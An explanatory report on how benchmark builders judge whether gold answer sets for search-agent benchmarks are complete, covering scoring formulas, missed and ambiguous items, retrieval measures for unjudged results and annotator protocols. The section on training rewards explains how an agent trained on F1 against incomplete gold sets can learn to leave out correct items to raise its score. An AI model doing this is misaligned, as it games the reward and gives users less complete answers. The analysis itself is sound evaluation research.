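# How benchmark builders establish that a gold answer set is complete

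## What a gold answer set is and why its completeness is hard to establish

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test questions with reference answers. Several recent benchmarks test search agents, which are AI systems that issue queries, read pages and compile an answer over many steps. In most of these benchmarks, the answer to each question is one short fact, such as a name or a date. In a smaller group, the answer is every item that meets a condition, so the agent has to find all the items, leave out everything else and decide when to stop looking.

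*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example, a question that asks for every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 1, 2010 to May 1, 2025, with the date, city, country and venue of each. The reference answer has 533 rows. A grading program matches the agent's table to those rows, using a language model where names vary, and scores the overlap.

That reference list is the gold set. A qualifying item is anything that meets the question's conditions, whether or not the gold set lists it. Ideally, the gold set contains every qualifying item and nothing else. But the grading program checks answers only against those 533 rows, so if the builders overlooked a concert, an agent that finds it loses marks for a correct answer.

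### The usual scores, and what they leave out

Let $S$ be the set of items an agent returns, $G$ the gold set, and $T$ the set of all qualifying items. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, score their 900 questions with the standard measures of information retrieval:

$$P = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|}, \qquad R = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision ($P$) is the share of the agent's items that appear in the gold set. Recall ($R$) is the share of the gold set that the agent found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two, so an agent gains little by padding its list with guesses. Exact-set match is stricter, since the agent passes only if its list $S$ is identical to the gold set $G$.

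Suppose an agent returns 500 Taylor Swift concerts and 490 of them are in the gold set. Its precision is 98%, its recall about 92% and its F1 about 95%, but it fails exact-set match, the same result as if it had returned nothing. Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent averaged an F1 of 81.9% on the DeepSearchQA questions but matched the gold set exactly on only 66.1% of them.

Agents have improved since. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave exactly the gold answer on 90.1% of 71 questions adapted from DeepSearchQA, 39 of which ask for a set. This percentage and the earlier one come from different questions and search tools, so comparing them measures progress only roughly. When the best agents fail one question in ten, a few faulty gold sets can account for a good part of those failures.

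$T$ appears nowhere in the formulas. The quantity that connects it to the gold set is gold coverage, the share of all qualifying items that the gold set contains:

$$\text{gold coverage} = \frac{|G \cap T|}{|T|}$$

A gold set is complete when this ratio equals 1. The definition follows Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, who study databases of facts such as Wikidata. They imagine an ideal database that holds every true statement, and define a real database's recall as the share of those statements it contains. (Benchmark builders use "recall" for the agent's score, so this report uses a separate term.) Razniewski and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that nothing in the database is false. That assumption does not always hold for gold sets. One that Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues audited counted eight US states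 as meeting a geographical condition, including Kentucky, which does not meet it.

An unlisted item is anything in the agent's returned set $S$ that is not in the gold set $G$. It may be a mistake by the agent or an omission by the builders, but either way it counts as the agent's mistake when precision is calculated.

The word "item" has different meanings in the F1 scores of two benchmarks. Wong and colleagues publish an "item-level" F1 in which an item is a single table cell, such as one venue. In the "Item-F1" of *Ko-WideSearch*, a Korean benchmark of the same type (Jeong, 2026), an item is a whole row, which is one member of the set. Jeong's sense is the relevant one here because completeness concerns members.

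### Why a failed search proves so little

One good source can show that an item belongs in the set. For example, a local newspaper's review establishes that Swift played Brisbane on February 4, 2010. Completeness is harder to establish because it means that nothing else belongs, and no review exists to show that a concert never happened. If a builder looks for a 534th concert and finds none, that is some evidence that the list is complete, but its strength depends on how good the search was. Gupta and colleagues describe the same difficulty for the agent, which must distinguish absence of evidence (the item has not turned up yet) from evidence of absence (there is no such item).

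Database researchers distinguish the closed-world assumption, under which any statement missing from a database is false, from the open-world assumption, under which it is unknown. Razniewski and colleagues find the closed-world assumption reasonable for a company's own records of staff and orders, but unrealistic for most large collections of facts from the web. Grading against a gold set applies the closed-world assumption, since any answer not on the list counts as wrong. Yet benchmark builders have often compiled that list from the open web, where the assumption is unsafe.

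Some evidence is enough to treat a list as complete. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, who moved questions from four older benchmarks onto a fixed collection of 553 million documents, accept a set as complete if a document lists all its members or gives their total number. They also accept it if the question draws on a fixed domain, such as the fifty US states, and the checkers have gone through every member. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark of misleading evidence, similarly requires list questions to have a defined domain of candidates and sufficiently complete records, because otherwise nobody could rule out a candidate that seems absent. A known total is especially useful. In an example from Razniewski and colleagues, if a reliable source gives the number of physics Nobel laureates as 218, then a list of 218 correct names is complete.

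Many questions have neither a trustworthy list nor a fixed domain. For these, the checkers in CMASS search list documents, named candidates and descriptions of the category until they have no plausible candidates left to resolve. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues call the result a best-effort judgment. Proving the set complete would require going through all 553 million documents, which they consider infeasible.

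The builders apply a stricter rule to named candidates. If the checkers suspect that a particular person belongs in the set but find no evidence either way, the failed search is not grounds for including or excluding that person, and the question stays out of the suite unless someone resolves the doubt. Excluding a candidate therefore takes a lot of work. In the questions about sets and aggregates, roughly 35% of the reasoning steps the builders kept show that some candidate does not qualify.

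It is slightly inconsistent that a failed search for evidence about a named candidate counts for nothing, while a failed search for further candidates helps to get the set accepted. The difference is defensible because an open doubt about a specific candidate is worse than a general doubt that someone is missing. A tenth search that finds nobody new also makes it more likely that the list is complete, though it doesn't prove it.

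### The evaluation paradox

In *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026) use this asymmetry to argue against hand-compiled gold sets in general. Judging whether an agent has found everything requires the complete list. For wide, open-ended questions, however, the relevant information is scattered across loosely connected sites, and no single page contains the whole answer. There is also no principled rule for when to stop, because neither a person nor an agent can know whether another hour of searching would turn up another item. The annotators who compile the gold set face the same task as the agents, so a question hard enough to test the agents is also too hard for the annotators to answer completely.

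When a gold set is incomplete, an agent loses marks for finding correct answers that the annotators missed, but loses none for missing them too. Past a certain point, the score therefore measures how closely the agent's answers match the annotators'.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a question about KAF, a virtual singer who performs as an animated character. Annotators had to find out whether KAF had ever presented a radio programme and, if there were several, name the one with the most episodes. In a pilot analysis, one annotator concluded that there had never been a programme, while another found a series with few episodes. A more systematic audit later found several series with substantially more. Although the question asks for only one title, annotators need the full list of programmes to be sure of the answer.

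A single anecdote cannot show how often gold sets fail in this way, but it does show that a person can finish a search, believe it is complete and be wrong. It also shows that more effort helps, since the audit found more than either annotator, though it may still have missed some answers.

Wu and colleagues add that agreement among annotators is weak evidence that an answer set is complete. People without specialist knowledge of an obscure singer will tend to miss the same shows, and so will agree on an incomplete list. Wu and colleagues therefore doubt the claim by Wong and colleagues that cross-checking by several people brings success close to 100%. Their suspicion is reasonable, but they did not measure these shared omissions.

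The argument goes too far in calling complete answers impossible for people to create. It requires both scattered sources and the lack of a stopping rule, and plenty of list questions have neither problem. Jeong asks for the low-cost airlines flying in Korea as of June 2026, of which there are nine. Jeong also asks who won in each of 17 provinces in each of two local elections, which makes 34 rows, and anyone can see whether a row is missing. Gupta and colleagues ask for all countries with between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. An annotator can check the World Bank's countries one by one and stop at the end of the list.

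So the paradox is a serious problem for KAF's radio shows but barely applies to Korean provinces. The Taylor Swift question falls between them, because its answer has hundreds of items but her tours are well documented. Even closed sets take considerable work, as Jeong notes that certifying a complete set takes far more effort than checking a single answer. Builders could avoid the paradox by asking only about closed sets, but they would give up the open-ended questions for which people most need a thorough search.

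### Missed, ambiguous and newly qualifying items

If an agent returns an unlisted item and can defend it, the builders may have missed that item, or the agent may have read the condition differently or applied it as of a different date. $T$ is not a single fixed set, because it depends on both the reading and the date. The audits by Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found clear cases of each kind of fault.

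A question asked how many of the novelist Louisa May Alcott's siblings were also siblings of Anna Alcott Pratt. The gold answer was two. The source data listed only sisters, but other documents record a brother who lived for two days. The builders missed him, although he counts as a sibling on any reading of the question and was born well over a century before it was written.

Another question asked for basketball players drafted into the NBA from 2015 to 2024, born in the first week of August, who averaged more than 15 points per game "in a season". Sasha Vezenkov met the scoring condition in the EuroLeague, a European competition, but the gold set omits him. The condition is ambiguous because "a season" could include a EuroLeague season or mean only an NBA season, and the gold set is complete only on the second reading.

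In a third case, the question asked how many times Margaret Atwood had been shortlisted for the Booker Prize, and the gold answer was five. The question gave no date, so its answer became outdated when *The Testaments* was shortlisted in 2019, after the builders had made their count.

These cases look identical in the score because in each one the grader marks a defensible answer wrong, but the natural repairs differ. A missed item should be added to the gold set, an ambiguous condition needs clearer wording, and a stale answer needs either a date in the question or a fresh count. Adding Vezenkov to the list would leave the wording vague, and adding Atwood's sixth shortlisting would work only until she is shortlisted again.

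Repairs do not always match the diagnosis. In the Alcott case, the auditors changed "siblings" to "sisters" and kept the answer at two, which fixes the question but hides that the original gold answer had left someone out. Some vague conditions are also harder to make precise than the basketball one. Razniewski and colleagues ask how many islands a country has, and whether islets and rocks count. Until someone decides what counts, no list can be judged complete or incomplete. They conclude that completeness makes sense only for well-defined sets, such as the members of the United Nations or a country's mountains above 1,000 metres.

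These faults can also contaminate research on why agents fail. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,674 agent runs that an automatic grader had marked wrong on five search benchmarks. Annotators discarded 431 of them for one of five reasons. Two of the reasons were a flawed benchmark question, which could mean ambiguous wording, several defensible answers or a stale gold answer, and a grader that had rejected an acceptable answer over an alias, a unit or a rounding convention. The grader's error can look like a gap in the gold set, but the set itself may be sound.

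### How builders respond

Benchmark builders have six main ways of making a gold set complete or showing how complete it is. They can have several people search independently and compare the results. They can take the list from a source that already aims to be complete, such as an official register, Wikipedia or a knowledge graph, which is a database of linked facts. They can use pooling, which merges what many search systems return and has judges assess only the merged list. After publication, they can check unlisted items that agents return and issue corrected versions of the gold set. They can have AI agents build the list and look for missing items. Or they can design the task so they know the complete answer from the start, as Wu and colleagues do in VERITAS.

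Three questions about these methods are in dispute. The first is whether tying the answer to a dated source or a fixed document collection settles completeness or leaves the same problem in another form. The second is whether the overlap between independent searches can support a trustworthy estimate of how many items are missing. The third is whether an incomplete gold set does much harm when the aim is to rank systems, since it might lower all their scores without changing their order.

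## How items missing from the gold set change precision, recall and F1

Suppose that every item in a gold set qualifies but some qualifying items are missing from it. Gold coverage, written $c$ from here on, is then simply $|G|/|T|$. A perfect agent returns all of $T$ and nothing else. Its list contains every gold item, so its measured recall is 1, but only a share $c$ of its list is in the gold set, so its measured precision is $c$. Its F1 is

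$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{1+c}$$

An agent that returns every correct item and nothing else gets an F1 of 0.947 when the gold set covers 90% of the correct items, 0.889 at 80% and 0.667 at 50%. When few items are missing, F1 falls by about half the missing share, because precision drops while recall stays at 1. Under exact-set match, the same agent fails if the gold set is missing even one item.

In July 2026, LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark scores, listed Moonshot's Kimi K3 model at an F1 of 95.0 on DeepSearchQA. A perfect agent would score about the same on a benchmark whose gold sets each contained 90% of the qualifying items.

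### Which items are missing matters as much as how many

Most agents also miss things. Say an agent finds a share $a$ of the qualifying items that the gold set lists and a share $b$ of those it omits. Then

$$\text{measured recall} = a, \qquad \text{true recall} = ca + (1-c)b$$

$$\frac{\text{measured precision}}{\text{true precision}} = \frac{ca}{ca + (1-c)b}$$

Any wrong items the agent returns lower both precisions equally, so they cancel out of the ratio.

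If the agent finds listed and unlisted items equally easily, $a$ equals $b$. Measured recall then equals true recall on average, and measured precision is true precision multiplied by $c$. This would happen if the builders had dropped items at random. A researcher who believed the omissions were random could trust the recall figures and treat the precision figures as too low.

But builders usually miss obscure items rather than a random sample, and an agent using similar search tools will tend to miss the same ones. Suppose a gold set has 80% coverage, and an agent finds 90% of the listed items but only 30% of the correct items missing from the set. Its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall is 78%. Its measured precision is only about 8% lower than its true precision, because it returns few unlisted items that could be wrongly marked as errors. If the agent finds nothing outside the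 gold set, its measured precision is accurate and its recall is overstated by a factor of $1/c$, where $c$ is the gold set's coverage.

Items missing from the gold set lower scores most for agents that search where the annotators did not, which can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose 50 items qualify and the gold set lists 40 of them. Agent A returns all 50, and Agent B returns 38 of the listed items. Against the gold set, A has an F1 of 0.89 and B has 0.97. Against all 50 qualifying items, A would have 1.00 and B would have 0.86.

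| | Measured precision | Measured recall | Measured F1 | True F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (all 50) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.889 | 1.000 |
| Agent B (38 listed) | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.974 | 0.864 |

Agent B's F1 is more than eight points higher than Agent A's, although B missed 12 items and A missed none. An agent that returns only listed items ties with A when it finds a share $c$ of the gold set, which is 32 items here. Its true recall is then $c^2$, or 64%. With 33 items, it scores higher than A.

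The example is deliberately extreme, since B finds none of the ten missing items. If B had found some of them, its measured F1 would have been lower and its true F1 higher. Later experiments examine whether reversals like this are common enough to change the rankings on real leaderboards.

### The ceiling on exact-set match

Under exact-set match, an agent that always gives the correct answer passes only the tasks whose gold sets are complete. If those tasks make up a fraction $q$ of the benchmark, its success rate is $q$. An agent can exceed $q$ only if, on some of the other tasks, it leaves out the same items the builders missed.

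This ceiling falls as lists get longer. If builders miss each item independently with probability $e$, a list of $n$ items is complete with probability $(1-e)^n$. At a 2% miss rate, a ten-item list is complete 82% of the time and a 34-item list only half the time. For a list as long as the 533 Taylor Swift concerts, even a 0.1% miss rate leaves a 41% chance that something is missing. In practice, omissions are not independent, since a builder who overlooks one leg of a tour misses several concerts together. For the same average miss rate, more lists are therefore complete than the formula predicts.

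Repeated attempts give a rough check on how many gold sets an agent can match. When Gupta and colleagues sampled up to eight answers per question from the Gemini agent, its rate of fully correct answers rose from 67% to 86%. Most of the single-attempt failures were therefore on questions whose gold sets an agent could match. The 86% may still include incomplete gold sets, because an agent can match an incomplete set by missing the same items.

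### When a correct answer looks like a mistake

Gupta and colleagues sort each response into one of four categories by comparing the agent's set $S$ with the gold set $G$. The last column gives the Gemini agent's results in their original evaluation.

| Category | Condition | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Fully Correct | $S$ and $G$ are identical | 66.09% |
| Fully Incorrect | $S$ contains no gold item | 9.95% |
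| Partially Correct | $S$ contains some gold items but not all | 13.66% |
| Correct with Extraneous Answers | $S$ contains all of $G$ and something more | 10.30% |

They interpret the last category as hedging, meaning that the agent adds doubtful items in case they are right, or fails to recognise that its search is finished. In their examples, one agent includes Pluto among the planets and another says that Vermont borders Maine. These examples are convincing, but they involve small sets that everyone knows to be complete. On an open-ended question, an agent that finds every gold item plus a correct one that the builders missed falls into the same category, so Agent A would count as hedging even though it answered perfectly.

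The published results don't show whether extra items are mistakes or valid answers missing from the gold set. Across the ten systems that Gupta and colleagues tested, between 10% and 21% of the responses that contained every gold item also contained something else. Some of these extras are surely mistakes. For example, GPT-5 Pro found the right list of botanists for one question but failed to remove those the question excluded. If all the Gemini agent's extras were valid, correcting the gold sets would make another 10% of its responses fully correct. The corrections could also mean that some responses no longer count as fully correct, because they had matched an incomplete set.

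Valid answers can also end up in the other failing categories. *Let the Agent Search* (2026) tests an agent on questions about dated facts in a knowledge graph, using a benchmark that keeps only one gold answer even when several are correct. One question asks who played for the football club Burnley from 1960 to 1968. The gold answer is Willie Morgan, but the agent answered Andy Lochhead, whom the graph also records as a Burnley player. On the benchmark's simple questions, 371 of the 406 agent answers marked wrong (91.4%) were correct but missing from the gold set.

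Evaluation software also treats answers missing from the gold set as errors. NVIDIA's *DeepSearchQA Evaluation for AI-Q Deep Researcher* defines "excessive answers" as answers not in the ground truth, and awards 75 points instead of 100 to a response that has every expected answer plus extras. The documentation for EvalScope, another evaluation tool, describes DeepSearchQA as penalising "excessive/hallucinated answers". An unlisted answer may be correct, but a developer who reads only that summary will probably conclude that the agent makes things up and should be more cautious.

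Automated diagnosis can also overlook items missing from the gold set. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) gives a language model the question, the gold answer and a record of the agent's steps, and asks it to classify the search as a success or one of four agent errors. One error, "premature stopping", means that the agent stopped before gathering everything in the gold answer. An agent that finds only the 40 listed items in the example would therefore not be classed as stopping too early, even though it missed the other 10. The failure labels that Liang and colleagues use, such as "Search Coverage Gap" and "Constraint Neglect", also attribute failures to the agent, but this is more defensible because their annotators first discarded runs where the question or the grader was at fault.

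### Using the score as a training reward

The consequences are more serious if developers train agents on these scores. In reinforcement learning, a model becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answer that earned higher rewards. If the reward is F1, an agent in the example gets 1.0 for returning the 40 listed items and 0.889 for returning all 50, so training favours the shorter list.

F1 can be rewritten to show when an extra item pays:

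$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|S \cap G|}{|S| + |G|}$$

Adding an item to an answer always increases the denominator of F1 by one, but increases the numerator only if the item is in the gold set. So an item raises the expected score only if its probability of being in the gold set is more than half the current F1. Whether the item qualifies has no separate effect. For an agent close to a perfect score, the threshold is about 50%. Such an agent might be 95% sure that an obscure concert took place, but if annotators list such concerts only 30% of the time, it gets a higher expected score by leaving the concert out.

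An agent can learn to withhold correct items only if the gold set's omissions are predictable. If builders miss items at random but list more than half of them, each qualifying item is still more likely than not to be listed, so returning every one remains the best policy. The omissions then only make the reward noisier and learning slower. If builders consistently miss items from small venues or foreign-language sources, the agent can learn to skip those sources, and its score will rise even though it finds fewer qualifying items. Exact-set match has the same problem and gives no partial credit.

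### Scoring unlisted items as unknown

All of these distortions come from counting an unlisted item as wrong. Information retrieval researchers have long had the same problem with documents. Their collections are too large to read in full, so judges mark some documents relevant and some nonrelevant, and leave the rest unjudged. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (Clarke, Culpepper and Moffat, 2015) describes three ways to treat an unjudged document, all with drawbacks: assume it is nonrelevant, delete it from the results before scoring, or publish the range of scores possible depending on whether it is relevant.

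Deleting unjudged items from an agent's list before scoring works badly with most gold sets, because they record only the items that qualify. Every other item is deleted, so the agent's precision is 100% however many guesses it made. To use this method, builders would also need a record of the candidates they had checked and rejected. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues publish something close to such a record. Of the 9,889 relevance judgments for their 71 DeepSearchQA questions, 2,910 mark documents that serve only to rule out a candidate.

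A range is easier to produce. If an agent returns $h$ listed items and $u$ unlisted items that nobody has checked, then

$$\frac{h}{|S|} \;\le\; \text{true precision} \;\le\; \frac{h+u}{|S|}$$

The lower bound on precision counts every unchecked item as wrong, and the upper bound counts every one as right. The bounds assume only that the listed items really qualify, and the order of the list doesn't matter. Agent A's precision is between 0.8 and 1, and Agent B's is exactly 1.

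Recall is harder to bound because it depends on the size of $T$. Its upper bound is $(h+u)/(|G|+u)$, which the agent reaches if all its unlisted items are right and nothing else is missing. It has no useful lower bound, since any number of other items could be undiscovered. A wide range may not show which agent is better, but it does show where checking would help. In the example, assuming no further items exist, Agent A overtakes Agent B on F1 if at least four of its ten unlisted items qualify, so adjudicating those ten items could settle the comparison.

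### Measures for ranked results

Search engines return ranked results, and researchers have designed special measures for ranked results with missing judgments. The best known is bpref, short for binary preference, which Buckley and Voorhees (2004) introduced in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*. It uses judged documents only and measures how often a system places nonrelevant documents above relevant ones. With $m$ known relevant documents,

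$$\text{bpref} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r}\left(1 - \frac{|n \text{ ranked above } r|}{m}\right)$$

where $r$ runs over the relevant documents that the system retrieved and $n$ over the first $m$ judged nonrelevant ones. Suppose there are two known relevant documents, and a system returns a relevant document, an unjudged one, a nonrelevant one and then the other relevant one. The first relevant document contributes 1, and the second contributes 1/2 because one nonrelevant document precedes it, so bpref is 0.75. The unjudged document has no effect.

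Buckley and Voorhees tested the measure bpref by randomly removing judgments from three collections built for TREC, a series of retrieval evaluations. As they removed more judgments, average scores on the standard measures fell steadily, while the average score on a variant of bpref rose slowly and stayed much closer to its original level.

Random removal is a favourable test, because it leaves the remaining judgments fair to every system. In practice, bpref is valid if, for a given system and rank, relevant and nonrelevant documents are equally likely to have been judged. Buckley and Voorhees warn that a good system with a new approach might break this condition. As partial reassurance, they report that in one collection bpref agreed closely with a standard measure across all 124 sets of results, although only 70 of those sets had supplied documents for judging. Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues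 (2007), in *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation*, instead build a less biased set of judgments automatically from the existing ones. They report more accurate evaluation than with bpref, especially when the human judgments are plentiful but heavily biased against some systems.

Rank-biased precision, which Moffat and Zobel (2008) proposed in *Rank-biased precision for measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, keeps the uncertainty visible. It models a reader who starts at the top and continues from each result to the next with a fixed probability $p$:

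$$\text{RBP} = (1-p)\sum_{i} r_i\,p^{\,i-1}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if the result at rank $i$ is relevant and 0 otherwise. An unjudged result at rank $i$ leaves $(1-p)p^{\,i-1}$ of the score undecided, and the sum of these amounts is the residual. If $p$ is 0.8 and only the third result is unjudged, the residual is 0.128. Given the reader model and accurate judgments, the true score lies between the scores obtained by counting that result as irrelevant and as relevant.

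Researchers who average over many queries usually report the lower bound as the score and discard the residual, as Park notes in *Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Precision* (2016). Park derives an interval for the average by assuming that every unjudged document has the same probability of being relevant. This interval is much narrower than the one that runs from treating all unjudged documents as irrelevant to treating them all as relevant, but it requires a value for that probability. Simulations without the equal-probability assumption gave smaller means and spreads for the uncertainty, because good systems put most of their relevant documents near the top, where judges had already looked.

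Bpref and rank-biased precision don't suit the lists that search agents produce. An agent asked for every concert on a tour may sort them by date, with no more confidence in the first row than in the last. Without a meaningful order, bpref can't usefully count the non-relevant items ranked above relevant ones, and the weights in rank-biased precision are arbitrary. The idea behind the residual still applies to unranked lists, because if every position gets the same weight, the residual equals the gap between the two precision bounds.

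Even for ranked results, most researchers still count unjudged documents as wrong. *One-Shot Labeling for Automatic Relevance Estimation* (2023) notes that the field has largely not adopted the special measures, although bpref is still sometimes used, for example in a 2026 study of searching for mathematical formulas, *Structure-Preserving Graph Contrastive Learning for Mathematical Information Retrieval*. More often, researchers publish the share of top results that have judgments alongside the usual score. Benchmark builders could easily do the same for lists. Agent A's figure would be 80% and Agent B's 100%, so readers would know that A's precision is provisional.

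### Estimates from sampled judgments

Evaluators can narrow the bounds by judging a random sample of the unknown items. If an agent returns 200 unlisted items, and 15 of a random sample of 20 turn out to qualify, the best estimate is that 150 of the 200 do. Li and Kanoulas (2017), in *Active Sampling for Large-scale Information Retrieval Evaluation*, use the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which generalises this to unequal chances of selection:

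$$\widehat{N} = \sum_{i} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

The sum covers the sampled items, $y_i$ is 1 if item $i$ is relevant and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that item $i$ entered the sample. A relevant item with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten relevant items. The estimated total is right on average, but ratios such as recall have a slight bias, which tends to shrink as the sample grows.

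This requires that every relevant item could have entered the sample. *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions* (Schnabel, Frazier and colleagues, 2016) states formally that any item that would contribute to the score must have a nonzero probability of selection. This is easy to ensure for precision, because the evaluator has the agent's whole list, but harder for recall, because the sample must also be able to include items that no agent returned. Li and Kanoulas draw their samples from documents that at least one system ranked highly, so their total leaves out any relevant document that no system ranked highly.

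The 2009 Legal Track at TREC, a test of searches for evidence in lawsuits, shows how to meet the condition for unranked results. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009) describes a task in which teams sorted 569,034 Enron emails into relevant and not relevant for each request. The organisers then divided the collection according to which teams had submitted each message, which gives 32 groups for five teams. Assessors judged a random sample from every group, including the messages that no team had submitted, and the organisers used these judgments to estimate precision, recall and F1.

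Sampling the messages that nobody submitted makes the recall estimates credible, but this is also where sampling is least efficient. If there are 500,000 such messages and assessors read 1,000 of them, each relevant message they find stands for 500, so finding one more or one fewer can change the estimate substantially. The method also needs a collection to sample from. Hedin and colleagues had a fixed set of emails, but a benchmark that uses the open web has no list of all possible concerts or radio shows. On the web, sampling can estimate an agent's precision well, but it can't account for items that nobody has found.

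### Wrong items in the gold set

A gold set may also contain items that do not qualify, which lowers recall instead of precision. If the gold set lists all 50 qualifying items plus ten wrong ones, a perfect agent has a precision of 1, a recall of 50/60 and an F1 of 0.909. It also fails exact-set match, so the ceiling $q$ should count only gold sets that are both complete and free of wrong items. If the gold set instead lists only 40 of the 50 qualifying items plus ten wrong ones, the perfect agent's precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8.

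An incorrect item in the gold set also reverses the misdiagnosis. The gold set that included Kentucky by mistake had eight states. If the other seven are the right answer, an agent that returns exactly those seven gets a recall of 87.5% and seems to have stopped too early. Gupta and colleagues' scheme would call its answer partially correct. Training on such a score can reward the agent for a false statement, which is arguably worse than rewarding it for leaving out a true one.

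Precision bounds are calculated as if every listed item were correct, so they don't account for wrong items in the gold set. Wrong items are much easier to find than missing ones, though, because a reviewer can check all 60 listed items one at a time.

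## Having several people search independently

The most direct way to find what one annotator missed is to have another annotator search from scratch. Two people rarely type the same queries or open the same pages, so each is likely to find something the other overlooked. The builders can then merge the lists and check every entry. Unless the checkers reject a correct item by mistake, the merged list contains every correct item that anyone found, so it covers at least as much as the best single list.

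People can also read almost any source. Gupta and colleagues describe GPT-5 Pro's attempt at a question about US airports. It found a spreadsheet that seemed to hold all the data, reported that it could not open the file, and stopped. Software developers can enable a model to open such files, but a person can also phone a venue or visit an archive.

The best argument for using people may be that they can settle what a condition means. If one annotator lists Sasha Vezenkov for his EuroLeague scoring and another leaves him out, the builders learn before publication that the basketball question is ambiguous. An annotator working alone would probably pick one reading without noticing the other.

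### A sound protocol

Before anyone searches, the builders write down the inclusion rule: what counts, as of which date, and which source to trust if two disagree. For the Taylor Swift question, they would have to decide whether a festival appearance belongs to a tour.

Evidence from medicine suggests that people miss more items when the rule for what to include is vague. Systematic reviewers try to gather every study on a medical question, screening the results of a database search by reading titles and abstracts. In *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues (2019) compared individual screeners with pairs. In one evaluation they cover, two people each screened records for three reviews. Both missed the fewest studies on the review with the narrowest question, which concerned one population, one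 intervention and one pathogen.

Next, two or more people search without seeing each other's work. Someone who starts from a colleague's table of 533 concerts will mostly confirm those entries, but someone who starts with an empty table has to find their own sources and may open one the colleague never saw. The builders can make this more likely by having one person start with official tour pages and another with local newspapers.

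Each searcher logs the queries, the pages and any judgment calls. In *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) repeated the work behind ten published medical reviews. After they corrected their own errors, one of the main reasons their results still differed was that the original reviewers had described their search methods and eligibility rules unclearly. Logs also show where nobody looked. For example, if no one searched in Portuguese, the Brazilian concerts need another search.

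The builders then merge the lists, match variant names so that no venue is counted twice, and note who found each item. They check every item that only one person found against the rule and a source. These items are the main benefit of extra searchers, but they are also the most likely to be wrong. A careful team also checks the shared items, since two people can copy the same mistake from the same website.

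When the annotators disagree, the builders should decide on the evidence and not assume that the newcomer is right. Hamilton and colleagues at first failed to reproduce eight of the ten reviews' main pooled results to within 10%. After they resolved the discrepancies, some of which were their own errors, the number of failures fell to five. If the builders change the rule, they have to recheck the items they accepted or rejected under the old wording.

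Finally, the builders record why they excluded each near miss. If an agent later returns an excluded candidate such as Vezenkov, the maintainers can look up the reason instead of repeating the research. Graders who want to treat only unchecked items as unknown can also use the record to see which candidates were rejected.

### Why a union and not a majority vote

Majority voting works well when several people label the same item, because every vote is a judgment. In a search, people often leave an item off their list because they never saw it, but a majority vote would count them as rejecting it.

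If each of three people independently finds a qualifying item with probability $p$, its chances of ending up on the final list are

$$P(\text{union}) = 1-(1-p)^3, \qquad P(\text{majority}) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

Both methods nearly always keep a famous item with $p = 0.9$. For an obscure item with $p = 0.3$, the union keeps it 66% of the time and the majority vote only 22%. One searcher would find it 30% of the time, and the majority vote does worse than one searcher whenever $p$ is below one half. Voting therefore discards most of the obscure items that the builders hired extra people to find.

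*A Study of Information Seeking and Retrieving. III. Searchers, Searches, and Overlap* (Saracevic and Kantor, 1988) measured how much searchers differ. Saracevic and Kantor took 40 questions from real users and gave each written question to five experienced searchers, who all used DIALOG, an online service for searching bibliographic databases. The people who had asked the questions then judged the results.

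| Number of searchers who found the item | Relevant or partly relevant | Not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,370 | 1,545 |
| 2 | 314 | 174 |
| 3 | 153 | 56 |
| 4 | 53 | 19 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 |

Together, the searchers found 1,897 relevant or partly relevant items. A majority vote (three of the five searchers) would have kept 213 of them, or 11%. An average search found about 14 such items per question, while the five searches together found about 47. When Saracevic and Kantor compared the searches in pairs, on average 18% of the relevant items in one search also appeared in the other.

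The table also shows that the union needs checking before it is published as a gold set. More than half of the items that only one person found were irrelevant, as were 36% of those that two people found.

Gold-set builders should expect more overlap than these searchers had. The searchers spent only about half an hour on each question, and "relevant" is a looser standard than "played a concert on this date". Users also judged only about half of the retrieved records, which may make the overlap look smaller than it was. But taking the union of the annotators' lists is useful whenever some correct items appear on only a minority of the lists, and this will happen even when careful people spend hours on a long list.

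Voting is useful after the annotators' lists are merged. Once every annotator has seen an item and the evidence for it, a vote to leave it out reflects a judgment about the item rather than a failure to find it.

### How DeepSearchQA and WideSearch used their annotators

Gupta and colleagues checked the DeepSearchQA answers in three phases. Each question's writer supplied an answer, and three reviewers then researched the question without seeing that answer. Next, the team compared the reviewers' results with the original. When they differed, the team moved to a conflict-resolution phase and decided whether the original answer needed updating, the reviewer was wrong, or the question was ambiguous. They removed the ambiguous questions.

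This is close to the protocol above, and its best feature is hiding the original answer from the reviewers. Its main weakness is that an answer gets further work only when the lists differ. If the question writer and the reviewers all miss the same country, their lists agree and the incomplete answer passes. Gupta and colleagues also don't report how often the reviewers disagreed with the original answer, how many answers the team changed or how many questions it dropped. A high correction rate would show that the original answers were unreliable and that the reviewers were finding real errors. A rate near zero would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either good answers or shared omissions. The later audits by Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues give some outside evidence.

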